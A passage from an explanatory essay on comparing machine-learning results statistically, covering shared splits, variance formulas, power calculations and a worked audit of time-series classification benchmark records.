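Dehghani and colleagues recommend comparing distributions of scores instead of single scores. Benchmark developers could make this possible across papers by publishing several fixed splits, as lists of files, and asking for a score on each. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Chou, 2024) already gives five such lists for IEMOCAP, separated by session. Vajjala and Balasubramaniam offer their ten OntoNotes splits to other licence holders, and several papers on time-series classification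 share a protocol with five splits.

With shared splits, a new team can subtract an older model's published scores from its own, split by split, without retraining the older model. Here is an invented example with five IEMOCAP sessions:

| Test session | Older model, published | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 73.0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 66.0% | 68.0% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 71.0% | 1.0 |
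| 4 | 64.0% | 65.0% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 73.0% | 74.5% | 1.5 |
| Mean | 69.0% | 70.3% | 1.3 |
| Standard deviation | 3.9 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

The scores for each session show that the new model did better in every one, and that most of the spread comes from sessions that are easy or hard for both models. If the older paper had printed only "69.0 ± 3.9", the new model's lead of 1.3 points would look like noise.

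The lists would also have to name the validation items. Antoniou and colleagues recommend using one validation speaker per fold but don't specify which one, so two teams could follow their protocol and still train on different speakers.

Using shared split lists doesn't match the teams' seeds or tuning, and the five score differences are not independent, because the training sets overlap heavily. With only ten actors, researchers also can't tell how the scores would vary with ten others. Researchers could overfit to the five published splits, although a design that suits only one unusual test set is less likely to score higher on all five.

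The computation required is a more serious objection for large models. Gorman and Bedrick needed a computing grid to retrain Flair on their random splits, and they warn that many researchers would not have the resources to do this. On IEMOCAP, almost no extra computation would be needed, because most teams already train one model per fold and publish only the average.

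## Calculating what a gap to a published score can support

Whether a gap is evidence of a real difference depends partly on how much the other paper discloses. Suppose that a new fake-speech detector averages 1.20% EER over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, and that the best published score on the same test is 1.50%. (All of these figures are invented.) The gap is 0.30 points, but the margin of error on it varies almost fourfold:

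| What the older paper discloses | 95% margin on the gap | Does a gap of 0.30 support a difference? |
|---|---|---|
| One score from one run | 0.76 | No |
| The mean and standard deviation of five runs | 0.36 | No |
| Five scores on five shared splits, correlated at 0.8 with the new detector's | 0.20 | Yes |

The 95% margin is half the width of a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true difference in 95% of repeated comparisons. If a gap is smaller than its margin, the two recipes may well be equally good. The table assumes that the older detector's scores vary as much as the new one's.

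### The variance of a difference

All three margins come from one formula, in which A and B are the two scores:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how much the two scores rise and fall together, and equals their correlation times the two standard deviations. If the scores are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances, so the difference is noisier than either score. If both scores have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). The standard deviation of the difference is then 1.41σ when ρ is 0 and 0.63σ when ρ is 0.8.

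*Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares a new way of drawing answers from a language model with an established one, self-consistency, on 600 problems with five seeds. The new method's scores have a standard deviation of 1.08 points and the older method's 0.40. If the two sets of scores were uncorrelated, their differences would have a standard deviation of √(1.08² + 0.40²) = 1.15. The differences for the five seeds are 3.51, 1.68, 1.74, 1.68 and 1.69, with a standard deviation of only 0.81, which implies a correlation of about 0.77. Pairing the scores by seed reduces the margin of error on the mean gain of 2.06 points from about 1.3 to 1.0. However, five pairs give only a rough estimate of a correlation, and one seed produced about twice the gain of the others.

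Someone who copies a score usually can't calculate the covariance and has to assume it is zero. This makes the margin too wide if the scores are positively correlated, but a guessed correlation could make it much too narrow.

### One published number

If each paper trained its model once, the variance of the gap is σ² + σ² = 2σ², and its standard deviation is √2 σ. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. Two single runs of equally good recipes will therefore differ by less than 1.96 × √2 σ = 2.77σ in 95% of cases. With σ = 0.25, the gap would have to exceed 0.69 points to fall outside that range.

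Averaging *m* runs of the new model reduces its share of the variance to σ²/*m*, but the published run still contributes a full σ²:

standard error of the gap = σ√(1/*m* + 1)

For five runs this is 0.25 × √1.2 = 0.274 points. The multiplier 1.96 is too small here because σ is itself an estimate from five runs. The *t*-distribution corrects for this, and its multiplier depends on the degrees of freedom, in this case one less than the number of runs. With four degrees of freedom the multiplier is 2.78, so the margin is 2.78 × 0.274 = 0.76 points. (The resemblance to the 2.77 above is a coincidence.)

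Training the new detector more times shrinks the margin of error, but never below 1.96σ, or 0.49 points, because the published score comes from a single run. At this level of noise, a gap of 0.30 points is therefore too small to show that the two detectors differ.

The calculation also assumes that the published run was not chosen for its score. If the older team reported the best of five runs by test score, that run would be expected to beat the detector's true mean by 1.16 standard deviations, so the true mean is probably nearer 1.50 + 1.16 × 0.25 = 1.79%. The gap of 0.30 would then understate the new detector's lead. If the new team also reports its best run, the two biases partly cancel, but we can't estimate by how much without knowing how many runs each team tried.

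When neither paper gives a standard deviation, a reader can turn the question around and ask how large it would have to be to explain the gap:

break-even σ = gap / (1.96 × √(1/*m* + 1/*k*))

*m* and *k* are the numbers of runs behind the two scores. For the invented detectors, with five runs for one score and one for the other, the result is 0.14 points. If the scores of such detectors usually vary by more than 0.14 points between seeds, the gap is weak evidence.

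A much larger gap can fail the same check. Wang and Yamagishi (2023), in *Spoofed Training Data for Speech Spoofing Countermeasure Can Be Efficiently Created*, trained their best detector three times and averaged 7.55% EER on In the Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of celebrities and politicians. They compared this with copied EERs of 15.00% and 33.00% and marked their own result as significantly better. Their significance tests used the average EER of the three runs and did not account for the spread between them. If the 15.00% came from one run, the break-even standard deviation is 7.45/(1.96 × √(1/3 + 1)) = 3.3 points. Seed variation of that size would be very large on familiar data, but the three cross-entropy runs of AASIST3 had standard deviations of 2.2 to 9.0 points on single test collections. The improvement may well be real, but judging it would require the spread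 of the three runs.

### A mean and standard deviation

If the older paper reports a mean over *k* runs with standard deviation *s*_B, and the new model has *m* runs with standard deviation *s*_A, then

standard error of the gap = √(*s*_A²/*m* + *s*_B²/*k*)

With five runs and a standard deviation of 0.25 on each side, the standard error of the difference is 0.158 points. Both sets of runs now contribute to the estimate of σ, which gives eight degrees of freedom, a multiplier of 2.31 and a margin of 0.36 points. If the two standard deviations differ noticeably, Welch's *t*-test adjusts the degrees of freedom.

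Missing details widen the margin:

| What is missing from the older paper | What to assume | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 0.36 |
| The standard deviation | The same spread as the new model, still with four degrees of freedom | 0.44 |
| Whether "± 0.25" is a standard deviation or a standard error | The standard error, so that single runs have a standard deviation of 0.56 | 0.68 |
| The number of runs and the standard deviation | One run, with the same spread as the new model | 0.76 |

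A gap below the margin doesn't show that the recipes are equally good. If the new detector really were better by 0.30 points, a comparison of five runs with five would detect this only about 40% of the time. The probability of detecting a true difference is the power of a comparison, and researchers often aim for 80%. For a true difference Δ, each model then needs about

*n* = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)²

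runs. The 1.96 sets the threshold for a significant result. The 0.84 places the true difference far enough above the threshold that 80% of observed gaps exceed it. For σ = 0.25 and Δ = 0.30, *n* is 10.9, or about 11 runs per model, and the *t*-distribution adds roughly one more. Detecting half the difference takes four times as many runs.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports this calculation for a project that trained language models to reason in Greek. It used 90% power, which replaces 0.84 with 1.28, and a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Detecting the project's largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 runs per recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would have taken about 40. Neither was feasible. The standard deviation was also uncertain because it came from three runs, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points.

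Five runs give a better estimate, but it is still imprecise. A standard deviation estimated at 0.25 from five runs has a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.72, so the number of runs needed in the EER example could be anywhere from 4 to 90. Such a calculation is best treated as a guide to the order of magnitude.

### Results for each split

Suppose the older paper lists its score on each of five published splits, and the new team runs its model once on each of the same splits. The team can then subtract the scores split by split. If *s*_d is the standard deviation of the *J* differences, the standard error of their mean is *s*_d/√*J*. The team doesn't have to guess the correlation between the two sets of scores, because *s*_d already reflects it.

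With a correlation of 0.8, *s*_d is 0.25 × √(2 × 0.2) = 0.158 points. The standard error is 0.158/√5 = 0.071, and the margin with four degrees of freedom is 0.20 points.

The margin of 0.20 assumes that the five differences are independent, but differences from random splits of one dataset are not independent. If each split uses 80% of the items for training, any two training sets share about 80% of their items, and any two test sets share about 20%. An unusual group of recordings can therefore push several differences in the same direction.

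This makes the uncertainty look too small in two ways. As with any correlated runs, averaging removes less noise, and the observed spread is itself too small, because whatever affects all the splits alike doesn't show up as spread. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, put both effects into a formula. Let σ² be the true variance of a single difference and ρ the correlation between the differences from two splits. Then

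- the observed variance *s*_d² is on average σ²(1 − ρ);
- the variance of the mean is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*J*), which is Bouthillier and colleagues' formula for correlated runs in another form.

Dividing the second by the first shows that the variance of the mean is (1/*J* + ρ/(1 − ρ)) times the average observed variance. The usual formula has only the 1/*J*. The value of ρ is hard to estimate from the results, so Nadeau and Bengio replace it with the share of the data used for testing, which gives

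variance of the mean difference ≈ (1/*J* + *n*_test/*n*_train) × *s*_d²

For five splits with 80% training and 20% test data, the bracketed term is 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45 instead of 0.20. The standard error of the EER difference rises from 0.071 to 0.106, and the margin rises from 0.20 to 0.29, which the gap of 0.30 only just exceeds. Adding splits shrinks 1/*J* but leaves the 0.25 unchanged, so the standard error can't fall below half of *s*_d.

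Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction by simulation. They drew 300 items from a letter-recognition dataset, compared two simple classifiers on them, and repeated this 500 times. At a 10% significance level, a sound test should find a difference between equally good classifiers 10% of the time. The uncorrected test did so at a rate they call "ridiculously high", while the corrected test stayed close to 10%. Using more than 15 splits hardly improved the corrected test's power.

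The correction is approximate because it assumes that a model's error on an item depends on the item and the training set's size, but not on which items the training set contains. Nadeau and Bengio acknowledge that the result can be too large or too small. The correction is still much safer than treating overlapping splits as independent.

### Predictions for each item

Some teams publish their model's answer to every test item, which allows a reader to separate the items' shared difficulty from real disagreements. Suppose that *b* items defeat only the older model and *c* items defeat only the new one, out of *n* in total. The gap in error rate is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and

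standard error of the gap = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*

Suppose that the fake-speech test has 10,000 recordings, and that one run of the older detector gets 150 wrong and one run of the new detector gets 120 wrong. A reader with only the percentages would have to treat the two detectors' errors as unrelated, and the margin for item sampling error would be 0.32 points. If the published answers show that both detectors got the same 90 recordings wrong, then the older one alone got 60 wrong and the new one alone got 30 wrong, and the margin shrinks to 0.19 points.

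This example treats the EER as an error rate at a fixed threshold, but the threshold depends on the test recordings, so a bootstrap is more accurate. The researcher draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, allowing repeats, and recalculates both EERs and the difference between them. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Correlated items should be drawn together. *VANTAGE-Bench*, for example, redraws whole tracked objects rather than single video frames, because the frames of one object are strongly correlated. In speech, the unit to draw is often the speaker.

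The margin of 0.19 applies only to these two trained detectors. For a claim about the training recipes, with only one run of the older recipe, the margin for seed variance is still 0.76, and item-level answers do not reduce it.

### When seed variance is larger than item sampling error, and when it is smaller

Two language-model studies from 2026 seem to disagree about which source of noise matters more:

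| | *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | *VANTAGE-Bench* |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers repeated | Training, with three seeds | The answers of one finished model, with three seeds |
| Test items | 1,000 | 104 to 1,195 per task |
| Standard deviation across seeds | 4.4 points | 0.09 to 0.42 points |
| Margin for item sampling error | ± 3.4 points | ± 2.3 to ± 7.6 points |

A standard deviation and a margin are on different scales. If the 3.4 is a 95% margin, the corresponding standard error is 1.7 points, so the Greek models varied about 2.5 times as much from training as from item sampling. In *VANTAGE-Bench*, item sampling is the larger source of variation, by a factor of roughly 3.5 to 15 depending on the task.

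Both findings can be true. To a first approximation,

variance of a score = training variance + item variance/*n*

where the item variance is that of a single item's result. *VANTAGE-Bench* never retrained its model, so the first term could not appear in its seed runs. The paper warns readers not to use these seed runs to judge whether two models differ. In the Greek study, each seed changed the initial values of the newly trained weights and the order of the training data. If its researchers had instead rerun one finished model in the same way as *VANTAGE-Bench*, they would probably have found very little variation too.

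Of the two terms, only the item term shrinks as the test grows. *The FID Lottery* (2026) shows this for image generators. It trained one recipe with 25 seeds and scored each resulting model on ten different samples of its images, using a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones. Retraining moved the score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images did. Scoring ten times as many images from one model would make that model's score more precise, but it wouldn't show how the other 24 models score.

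Repeating only part of the training can also miss most of the variance. *GSLM2* (2026) examines a system in which an encoder turns speech into a sequence of units and a language model learns from those units. Under a model that adds up the sources of variance, the encoder's seed accounts for 67% to 98% of the total, depending on the test. A team that downloads one encoder and trains five language models on its output would report a standard deviation that leaves out the variance from the encoder's seed.

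The Greek study's standard deviation of 4.4 points comes almost entirely from one of its three runs, which scored 68.7 while the other two scored 76.2 and 76.4. In that run, the model failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. This looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation between runs, and the normal distribution behind these formulas describes such failures poorly.

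### What varying only the seed leaves out

Bethard objects that readers can't use a set of runs differing only in their seeds to answer either of two questions they may have. The first is which design produces the best single model, as on a leaderboard. Bethard considers most runs with arbitrary seeds inferior versions of that model, and would instead compare the best tuned model of each design on resampled test sets. The second is which design produces the better family of models across all settings, and varying the seed covers only a small part of those settings.

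Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, ran an experiment that separates these questions. They retrained BART, a language model, to summarise news articles, with and without a method called R3F that keeps the model from drifting too far from what it learned in pretraining. The published R3F scores were the best of ten runs with unknown seeds. Hagmann and colleagues trained R3F in 30 configurations: five seeds, three strengths of the method and two types of random noise. They trained the baseline with 18 seeds. The score, ROUGE-1, measures how many words a summary has in common with a human-written one, and higher is better:

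| Comparison | Baseline | R3F | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model of each | 44.15 | 44.72 | R3F ahead by 0.57 |
| All configurations | 44.15 | 41.06 | Baseline ahead by 3.09 |

Both differences are statistically significant, so Bethard's two questions have opposite answers here. The main cause was the strength of the method, which accounted for 15.0% of the variance in the R3F scores, compared with 0.7% for the seed. A study that fixed the strength and varied only the seed could have favoured either side, depending on the strength it used.

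Most of the variance is between individual summaries, and this averages out over a large test set. The seed accounts for only a small share, but it affects the whole set, so its effect does not average out. In points, the seed's share corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.1, which is larger than R3F's lead of 0.57 in the best-model comparison.

The comparison over all configurations is also somewhat unfair to R3F, because R3F's average includes the highest of the three strengths, which performed poorly and which normal tuning would have rejected. Only the seed varied for the baseline. Repeating the whole tuning procedure, as Bouthillier and colleagues recommend, might have favoured R3F instead. A family's average also depends on the range of settings, and Hagmann and colleagues acknowledge that there are no agreed rules for choosing that range.

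Bethard is therefore right that runs that vary only the seed can't settle either of the two questions. They can answer the narrower question of how two recipes compare on average at their stated settings, which is useful to someone who plans to train a published recipe as it stands. The claim in the EER example should likewise be limited to saying that the new detector does better at the settings both teams used, since other settings might change the result.

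### Averages over several datasets

Many papers claim a new record because their model has the best average over several datasets. If the claim concerns only those datasets, the noise in the average comes from the noise in each score. For *k* datasets with independent score differences, the variance of the average difference is the sum of the variances of those differences divided by *k*². If the claim is that the model is better in general, the reader also needs to know whether its lead is consistent across datasets.

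Oh (2026), in *Position*, a paper from May 2026, argues that "state of the art" implies more than a better average, and proposes three checks that need no new experiments:

- **Effect size.** The average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences across datasets should be above 0.2.
- **Win rate.** The model with the better average should win on more than 60% of the datasets.
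- **Breakdown point.** Reversing the ranking should require removing more than 20% of the datasets, starting with the most favourable ones.

Oh applied the checks to ten public leaderboards, comparing every pair among the top 20 models, or among 14 where there were fewer than 20. In more than half of the pairs, the model with the better average failed at least one check. The share ranged from 39% on a test of general knowledge to 75% on a time-series forecasting benchmark. It was 46% on the Open ASR Leaderboard for speech recognition, which had eight datasets at the time. The top two systems on that leaderboard differed by 0.11 points of word error rate.

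The failure rate also depended on the metric. The same forecasting models on the same datasets failed in 62% of pairs with average absolute error and in 75% with average squared error, which gives more weight to a few very large errors.

Adding more datasets didn't solve the problem in Oh's test on the general-knowledge benchmark, where the failure rates stayed about the same with anywhere from 7 to 57 subjects sampled. More datasets make an average more precise, but a model's strengths remain just as uneven.

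The comparison of S5 with the updated S4 on the Long Range Arena passes all three checks. S5 leads by an average of 1.37 points across the six tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.29, so the effect size is 1.07. S5 wins on five of the six tasks, and S4 would move ahead only if S5's four best tasks were removed. The lead is therefore fairly consistent across tasks. But the checks treat every score as exact, so they can't rule out that S5 had luckier seeds or better tuning.

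A significance test across datasets is limited by the number of datasets. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common choice, ranks the score differences by size and checks whether the wins outweigh the losses. With five datasets, even a model that wins on all of them gets a *p*-value of 2/2⁵ = 0.0625, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. With six, a model has to win on all of them to reach it. S5 loses on one of six and gets a *p*-value of 0.09. On the Open ASR Leaderboard, only 9% of model pairs reached 0.05, partly because the test has little power with eight datasets.

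One objection to Oh is that the average is the right comparison for a user who may care only about average performance. Oh accepts this for choosing a model but not for claiming general superiority, and suggests that authors write "achieves lowest average error" when that is what they have shown. The thresholds are conventions, and a specialised model can fail the win-rate check and still be the best choice for its speciality. The checks are most useful as a description beside the average, since a reader can calculate all three from any table that gives per-dataset scores.

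## A worked case from time-series classification

Three papers from 2024 and 2025 report successive record averages of 64.3%, 67.8% and 68.0% on one benchmark for long time series. The second and third papers copied the older scores but also reused the older splits, which few teams do. Whether each new record reflects a better model still depends on the noise, the size of the test sets and how each team chose its settings.

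### One table in three papers

Walker, McLeod and colleagues (2024) set up the benchmark in *Log Neural Controlled Differential Equations*. They started with the University of East Anglia (UEA) archive of time-series classification tasks and kept the six datasets with the longest series among those with more than 200 recordings. In EigenWorms, for example, a model assigns worms to five classes by their movements. Walker and colleagues pooled the archive's official training and test parts and drew new random splits, with 70% of the recordings for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. A model's score on a dataset is its mean test accuracy over five such splits.

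Their own model, Log-NCDE, treats a series as a continuous path that drives a hidden state. It summarises whole stretches of the path at once, which saves computation. Rusch and Rus (2024), in *Oscillatory State-Space Models*, introduced LinOSS, a state-space model whose hidden values swing like pendulums pushed by the input. The better of its two versions, LinOSS-IM, gradually loses energy and so forgets old input. Boyer, Rusch and Rus (2025), in *Learning to Dissipate Energy in Oscillatory State-Space Models*, introduced D-LinOSS, which learns how quickly each pendulum loses energy. The three models scored as follows (mean ± standard deviation over five splits):

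| Dataset | Time steps | Classes | Log-NCDE | LinOSS-IM | D-LinOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenWorms | 17,984 | 5 | 85.6 ± 5.1 | 95.0 ± 4.4 | 93.9 ± 3.2 |
| SelfRegulationSCP1 | 896 | 2 | 83.1 ± 2.8 | 87.8 ± 2.6 | 88.9 ± 3.0 |
| SelfRegulationSCP2 | 1,152 | 2 | 53.7 ± 4.1 | 58.2 ± 6.9 | 58.6 ± 2.3 |
| EthanolConcentration | 1,751 | 4 | 34.4 ± 6.4 | 29.9 ± 0.6 | 29.9 ± 0.6 |
| Heartbeat | 405 | 2 | 75.2 ± 4.6 | 75.8 ± 3.7 | 75.8 ± 4.9 |
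| MotorImagery | 3,000 | 2 | 53.7 ± 5.3 | 60.0 ± 7.5 | 61.1 ± 2.0 |
| Average | | | 64.3 | 67.8 | 68.0 |

Rusch and Rus copied seven rows from Walker and colleagues, and Boyer and colleagues copied those seven plus the two LinOSS rows. However, both teams also matched parts of the earlier experimental setup. Rusch and Rus split the data with the same random seeds and searched the same hyperparameter grid, which has 162 combinations for LinOSS. Boyer and colleagues searched the same grid and also used the seed to determine each split.

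This is much better than usual practice, although sharing seeds doesn't give different networks the same initial weights. The scores for older models such as S5 and Mamba still depend on how well Walker and colleagues trained other people's designs. None of the three papers reports scores for individual splits, so readers can't pair the scores across models.

### What the two leads support

None of the papers gives an uncertainty for the six-dataset average, but a reader can calculate one from the printed standard deviations. The following figures come from that calculation and not from the papers. If *s*_A and *s*_B are two models' standard deviations on a dataset, and the rows count as unpaired, then

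standard error of the average gap = √(Σ(*s*_A² + *s*_B²)/5)/6

where the sum runs over the six datasets. The squared standard deviations add up to 52.9 for D-LinOSS and 144.0 for LinOSS-IM, so the standard error of the gap between them is √(196.9/5)/6 = 1.05 points.

The five splits of a dataset overlap, so this figure is too small. Nadeau and Bengio's correction replaces 1/5 with 1/5 + 15/70, which multiplies the standard error by 1.44. They derived it for paired differences, so it is only a rough guide here.

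| Comparison | Gap | Standard error | 95% margin | Standard error, corrected for overlap | 95% margin, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-LinOSS over LinOSS-IM | 0.25 | 1.05 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| LinOSS-IM over Log-NCDE | 3.50 | 1.26 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 3.7 |

D-LinOSS's lead is about a quarter of its standard error, so the benchmark gives no real evidence that D-LinOSS is more accurate than LinOSS-IM. The scores are consistent with a true difference of a point or two in either direction.

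LinOSS-IM's lead over Log-NCDE is much better supported. The lead exceeds the simple margin and falls just short of the corrected one. LinOSS-IM also beats Log-NCDE on five of the six datasets, and it would still lead by 2.3 points without EigenWorms, the dataset where it gains most. Rusch and Rus call its average "significantly higher" but report no significance test.

Scores for each split could show whether the 3.5-point lead exceeds the margin of error. If the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.5 across the shared splits, the corrected standard error would fall from 1.8 to 1.3 points and the margin would be about 2.7 points, so the lead would be clear. If the correlation were near zero, pairing the scores by split would change almost nothing.

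All three papers also report results on PPG-DaLiA, in which a model estimates a person's heart rate from wrist sensors. The mean squared error over five runs, in units of 0.01, averages 9.56 ± 0.59 for Log-NCDE, 6.4 ± 0.23 for LinOSS-IM and 6.16 ± 0.73 for D-LinOSS, where lower is better. LinOSS-IM leads Log-NCDE by about eleven standard errors, which strengthens the case for LinOSS-IM over Log-NCDE. D-LinOSS leads LinOSS-IM by less than one. All the runs use one fixed split, in which each of the fifteen people contributes data to both the training and the test part, so the result may not carry over to new people.

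### Test sets of 36 to 85 recordings

EigenWorms has 259 recordings in the archive. Walker and colleagues found 23 duplicates and removed them. Otherwise, a random split could put copies of the same recording in both the training and test sets. Of the remaining 236 recordings, 36 are in the test set, so each test recording is worth 2.8 percentage points of accuracy.

The printed scores confirm this size. A mean over five test sets of 36 recordings has to be a whole number of correct answers divided by 180. The three EigenWorms scores of 85.6%, 95.0% and 93.9% correspond to 154, 171 and 169 correct answers. The same reasoning works for the other five datasets, and all eighteen scores of the three models fit:

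| Dataset | Test recordings per split | Points per recording | Log-NCDE, correct | LinOSS-IM, correct | D-LinOSS, correct | Answers over five splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenWorms | 36 | 2.8 | 154 | 171 | 169 | 180 |
| SelfRegulationSCP1 | 85 | 1.2 | 353 | 373 | 378 | 425 |
| SelfRegulationSCP2 | 57 | 1.8 | 153 | 166 | 167 | 285 |
| EthanolConcentration | 79 | 1.3 | 136 | 118 | 118 | 395 |
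| Heartbeat | 62 | 1.6 | 233 | 235 | 235 | 310 |
| MotorImagery | 57 | 1.8 | 153 | 171 | 174 | 285 |
| Total | 376 | | 1,182 | 1,234 | 1,241 | 1,880 |

D-LinOSS's record of 68.0% therefore comes from seven more correct answers out of 1,880. It gained nine on three datasets and lost two on EigenWorms. LinOSS-IM's lead over Log-NCDE comes from 52 answers.

The counts also show how the papers calculated their standard deviations. On EthanolConcentration, LinOSS-IM got 118 answers right over five splits. Five whole numbers that add up to 118 can't be closer together than 23, 23, 24, 24 and 24. The smallest possible standard deviation is therefore 0.7 points with the usual formula, which divides by four, and 0.6 with the formula that divides by five. The paper reports 0.6, which fits only the second formula. Several of Walker and colleagues' figures also fit only that formula, which is a common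 default in software but underestimates the spread when there are few runs.

Correcting for this raises every standard error above by 12%. The margin of error for LinOSS-IM's lead over Log-NCDE becomes 2.9 points without the overlap correction and 4.1 with it. The 3.5-point lead is still good evidence, but a cautious reader would want the paired scores before calling it established.

The EthanolConcentration scores also vary less than expected. The score of a model with 30% accuracy should vary by about 5 points between random test sets of 79 recordings, according to the formula for item sampling error, yet LinOSS-IM and D-LinOSS each got 23 or 24 answers right on every split. The papers don't comment on this, and explaining it would require the individual answers. The scores are also close to the 25% that guessing would give with four balanced classes. On SelfRegulationSCP2 and MotorImagery,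 which have two classes each, no model in the three papers averages more than 61.1%, so models do only slightly better than guessing on half of the benchmark.

### How each team chose its settings

Walker and colleagues chose each model's settings using only its validation accuracy on one fixed random split, then tested those settings on five other splits. All the splits draw on the same recordings, so most items in a later test set had already been used in the tuning, but this applies equally to every model tuned the same way.

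The small validation sets are a bigger problem. The one for EigenWorms has 35 recordings, so luck can easily decide which of many configurations scores highest. Walker and colleagues selected a configuration once per model and dataset, so the spread between the five test runs doesn't include the variation from this selection.

Rusch and Rus write that they followed this procedure exactly. Boyer and colleagues instead trained each of the 162 configurations on five seeds (810 runs per dataset) and reported "the average test accuracy for the top performing model instances". They do not specify in the main text or the appendices whether they picked the top performers by validation or test accuracy. An appendix lists the "best performing hyperparameters", which could mean either. Readers can look for the rule in their published code.

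Choosing by validation accuracy over five splits would be legitimate, though it would make the choice of settings more stable for D-LinOSS than it was for the older models. If Boyer and colleagues chose by test accuracy, the best of 162 equally good configurations would, on average, score about 2.7 standard errors above their true mean. With a typical standard deviation of 5 points, a mean over five splits has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the bias could be as large as 6 points on a dataset. The real bias would be smaller, because the configurations share splits and some are much worse than others, but even a small fraction of 6 points would exceed D-LinOSS's lead of 0.25 points.

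Boyer and colleagues did use test scores to choose how to set the model's initial values. They compared four methods, each with four ranges, by the highest test scores on SelfRegulationSCP1, Heartbeat and MotorImagery, and used the winning method for all their main results. On those three datasets D-LinOSS leads LinOSS-IM by an average of 0.7 points, and on the other three it trails by 0.2. Both differences are well within the noise, but they fit the pattern one would expect if the choice had slightly raised scores on the first three.

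LinOSS-IM's score also depends on a design choice. The model needs non-negative values for the numbers that control how fast its pendulums swing. Rusch and Rus mainly did this by replacing negative values with zero, and in an appendix they tried squaring the values instead:

| Version of LinOSS-IM | EigenWorms | Six-dataset average |
|---|---|---|
| Negative values become zero | 95.0 ± 4.4 | 67.8 |
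| Squared values | 88.9 ± 2.5 | 67.1 |
| Squared values, other initial values | 74.4 ± 31.3 | 64.0 |

The first two versions differ by 0.7 points, almost three times D-LinOSS's lead. The third scores slightly below Log-NCDE, mostly because its results on EigenWorms are very unstable. Rusch and Rus justify their main version by its flexibility, since it lets the model switch off parts of itself. They may therefore have chosen it before seeing these scores.

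To support their claim of a new record, Boyer and colleagues take the better of the two original LinOSS versions on each dataset. The resulting average, 67.9%, is still below D-LinOSS's 68.0%. Doing the same with the first two versions in the table above gives 68.6%. This isn't a fair score for LinOSS, because it uses the test results to pick a version for each dataset, but it shows how easily a few such choices can produce a gain larger than the one in dispute.

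### The same rows in 2026

*TIDES* (Soydan, Bessa and colleagues, 2026) presents a state-space model for irregularly timed data and reports the highest average in its table, 66.1%. The paper copies the rows for Log-NCDE, S5 and other models from Walker and colleagues but leaves out LinOSS and D-LinOSS. With those rows included, TIDES would rank third, behind D-LinOSS and LinOSS-IM.

TIDES leads Log-NCDE by 1.8 points, or about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the rows as unpaired. The two models' evaluations were also less closely matched than those of LinOSS-IM and Log-NCDE. TIDES's accuracies are consistent with test sets of 35 recordings for EigenWorms, 61 for Heartbeat and 84 for SelfRegulationSCP1. Each set is one recording smaller than in the older papers, so the splits can't be identical. Soydan and colleagues also searched over sixteen kinds of settings, including whether the model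 reads the series in both directions. Five of their six final configurations do, but Walker and colleagues' grid did not include that option. The lead may therefore come from the extra tuning or the reading direction rather than the new design.

*Faithful Embeddings of Irregular and Asynchronous Data for Online Log-NCDEs* (Walker, Bloch and colleagues, 2026), by the original team, reuses the 2024 scores of S5, LRU, S6 and Mamba on the full series. The team reran these models after deleting 30%, 70% or 95% of the observations, to test how well each model handles missing data. Neither 2026 paper reports new full-series runs of the models whose scores were copied, so those scores still come from one set of runs in 2024.

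The runs with missing data give some idea of how stable the copied scores are. S5 averaged 61.8% in 2024 on the full series and 63.4% in 2026 with 30% of the observations deleted. Chance is enough to explain this 1.6-point gap, although deleting data may occasionally help a model. The gap is about 1.2 standard errors if the new runs vary as much as the old ones, and it is more than six times D-LinOSS's lead over LinOSS-IM. S6 fell from 62.0% to 58.4%, and a reader can't tell how much of that drop comes from the missing observations and how much from comparing new runs with old ones.

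Walker and colleagues also ran a matched comparison in the 2026 paper, feeding the incomplete series to one of their models in four ways while keeping its architecture, hyperparameters, splits and seeds the same. They then ranked each version against seven other models on every dataset. Their new method of representing the observations had an average rank of 3.03 across the three deletion levels, against 3.39 for the usual smooth interpolation between observations (lower is better). The advantage is modest, since interpolation did slightly better with 70% of the observations missing.

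## Running a matched baseline of one's own

A team with a new model can compare it with the older model's published score or retrain the older model in its own set-up. Either choice can make the comparison unfair.

### Copying or re-running

The argument for copying the published score is that the older model's developers wanted it to do well and knew which settings mattered. A team with a rival model has less reason to spend weeks on the baseline, and a careless re-run makes the new model look better.

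*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this problem in an audit of research on SMOTE, a 2002 method for datasets in which one class is rare. SMOTE adds artificial examples of the rare class, each at a random point on the line between a real example and one of its nearest neighbours. Of 69 studies that proposed a method for such data, 68 ranked their own method best. This may be partly because researchers rarely publish a method that loses to its baselines. One team chose its method's settings from 294 combinations but tried only two for SMOTE. In 35 of the 71 studies whose evaluation the audit examined, the researchers had chosen settings using results on the evaluation data. The audit favoured highly cited papers, however, and this practice was less common in a random sample of the wider literature.

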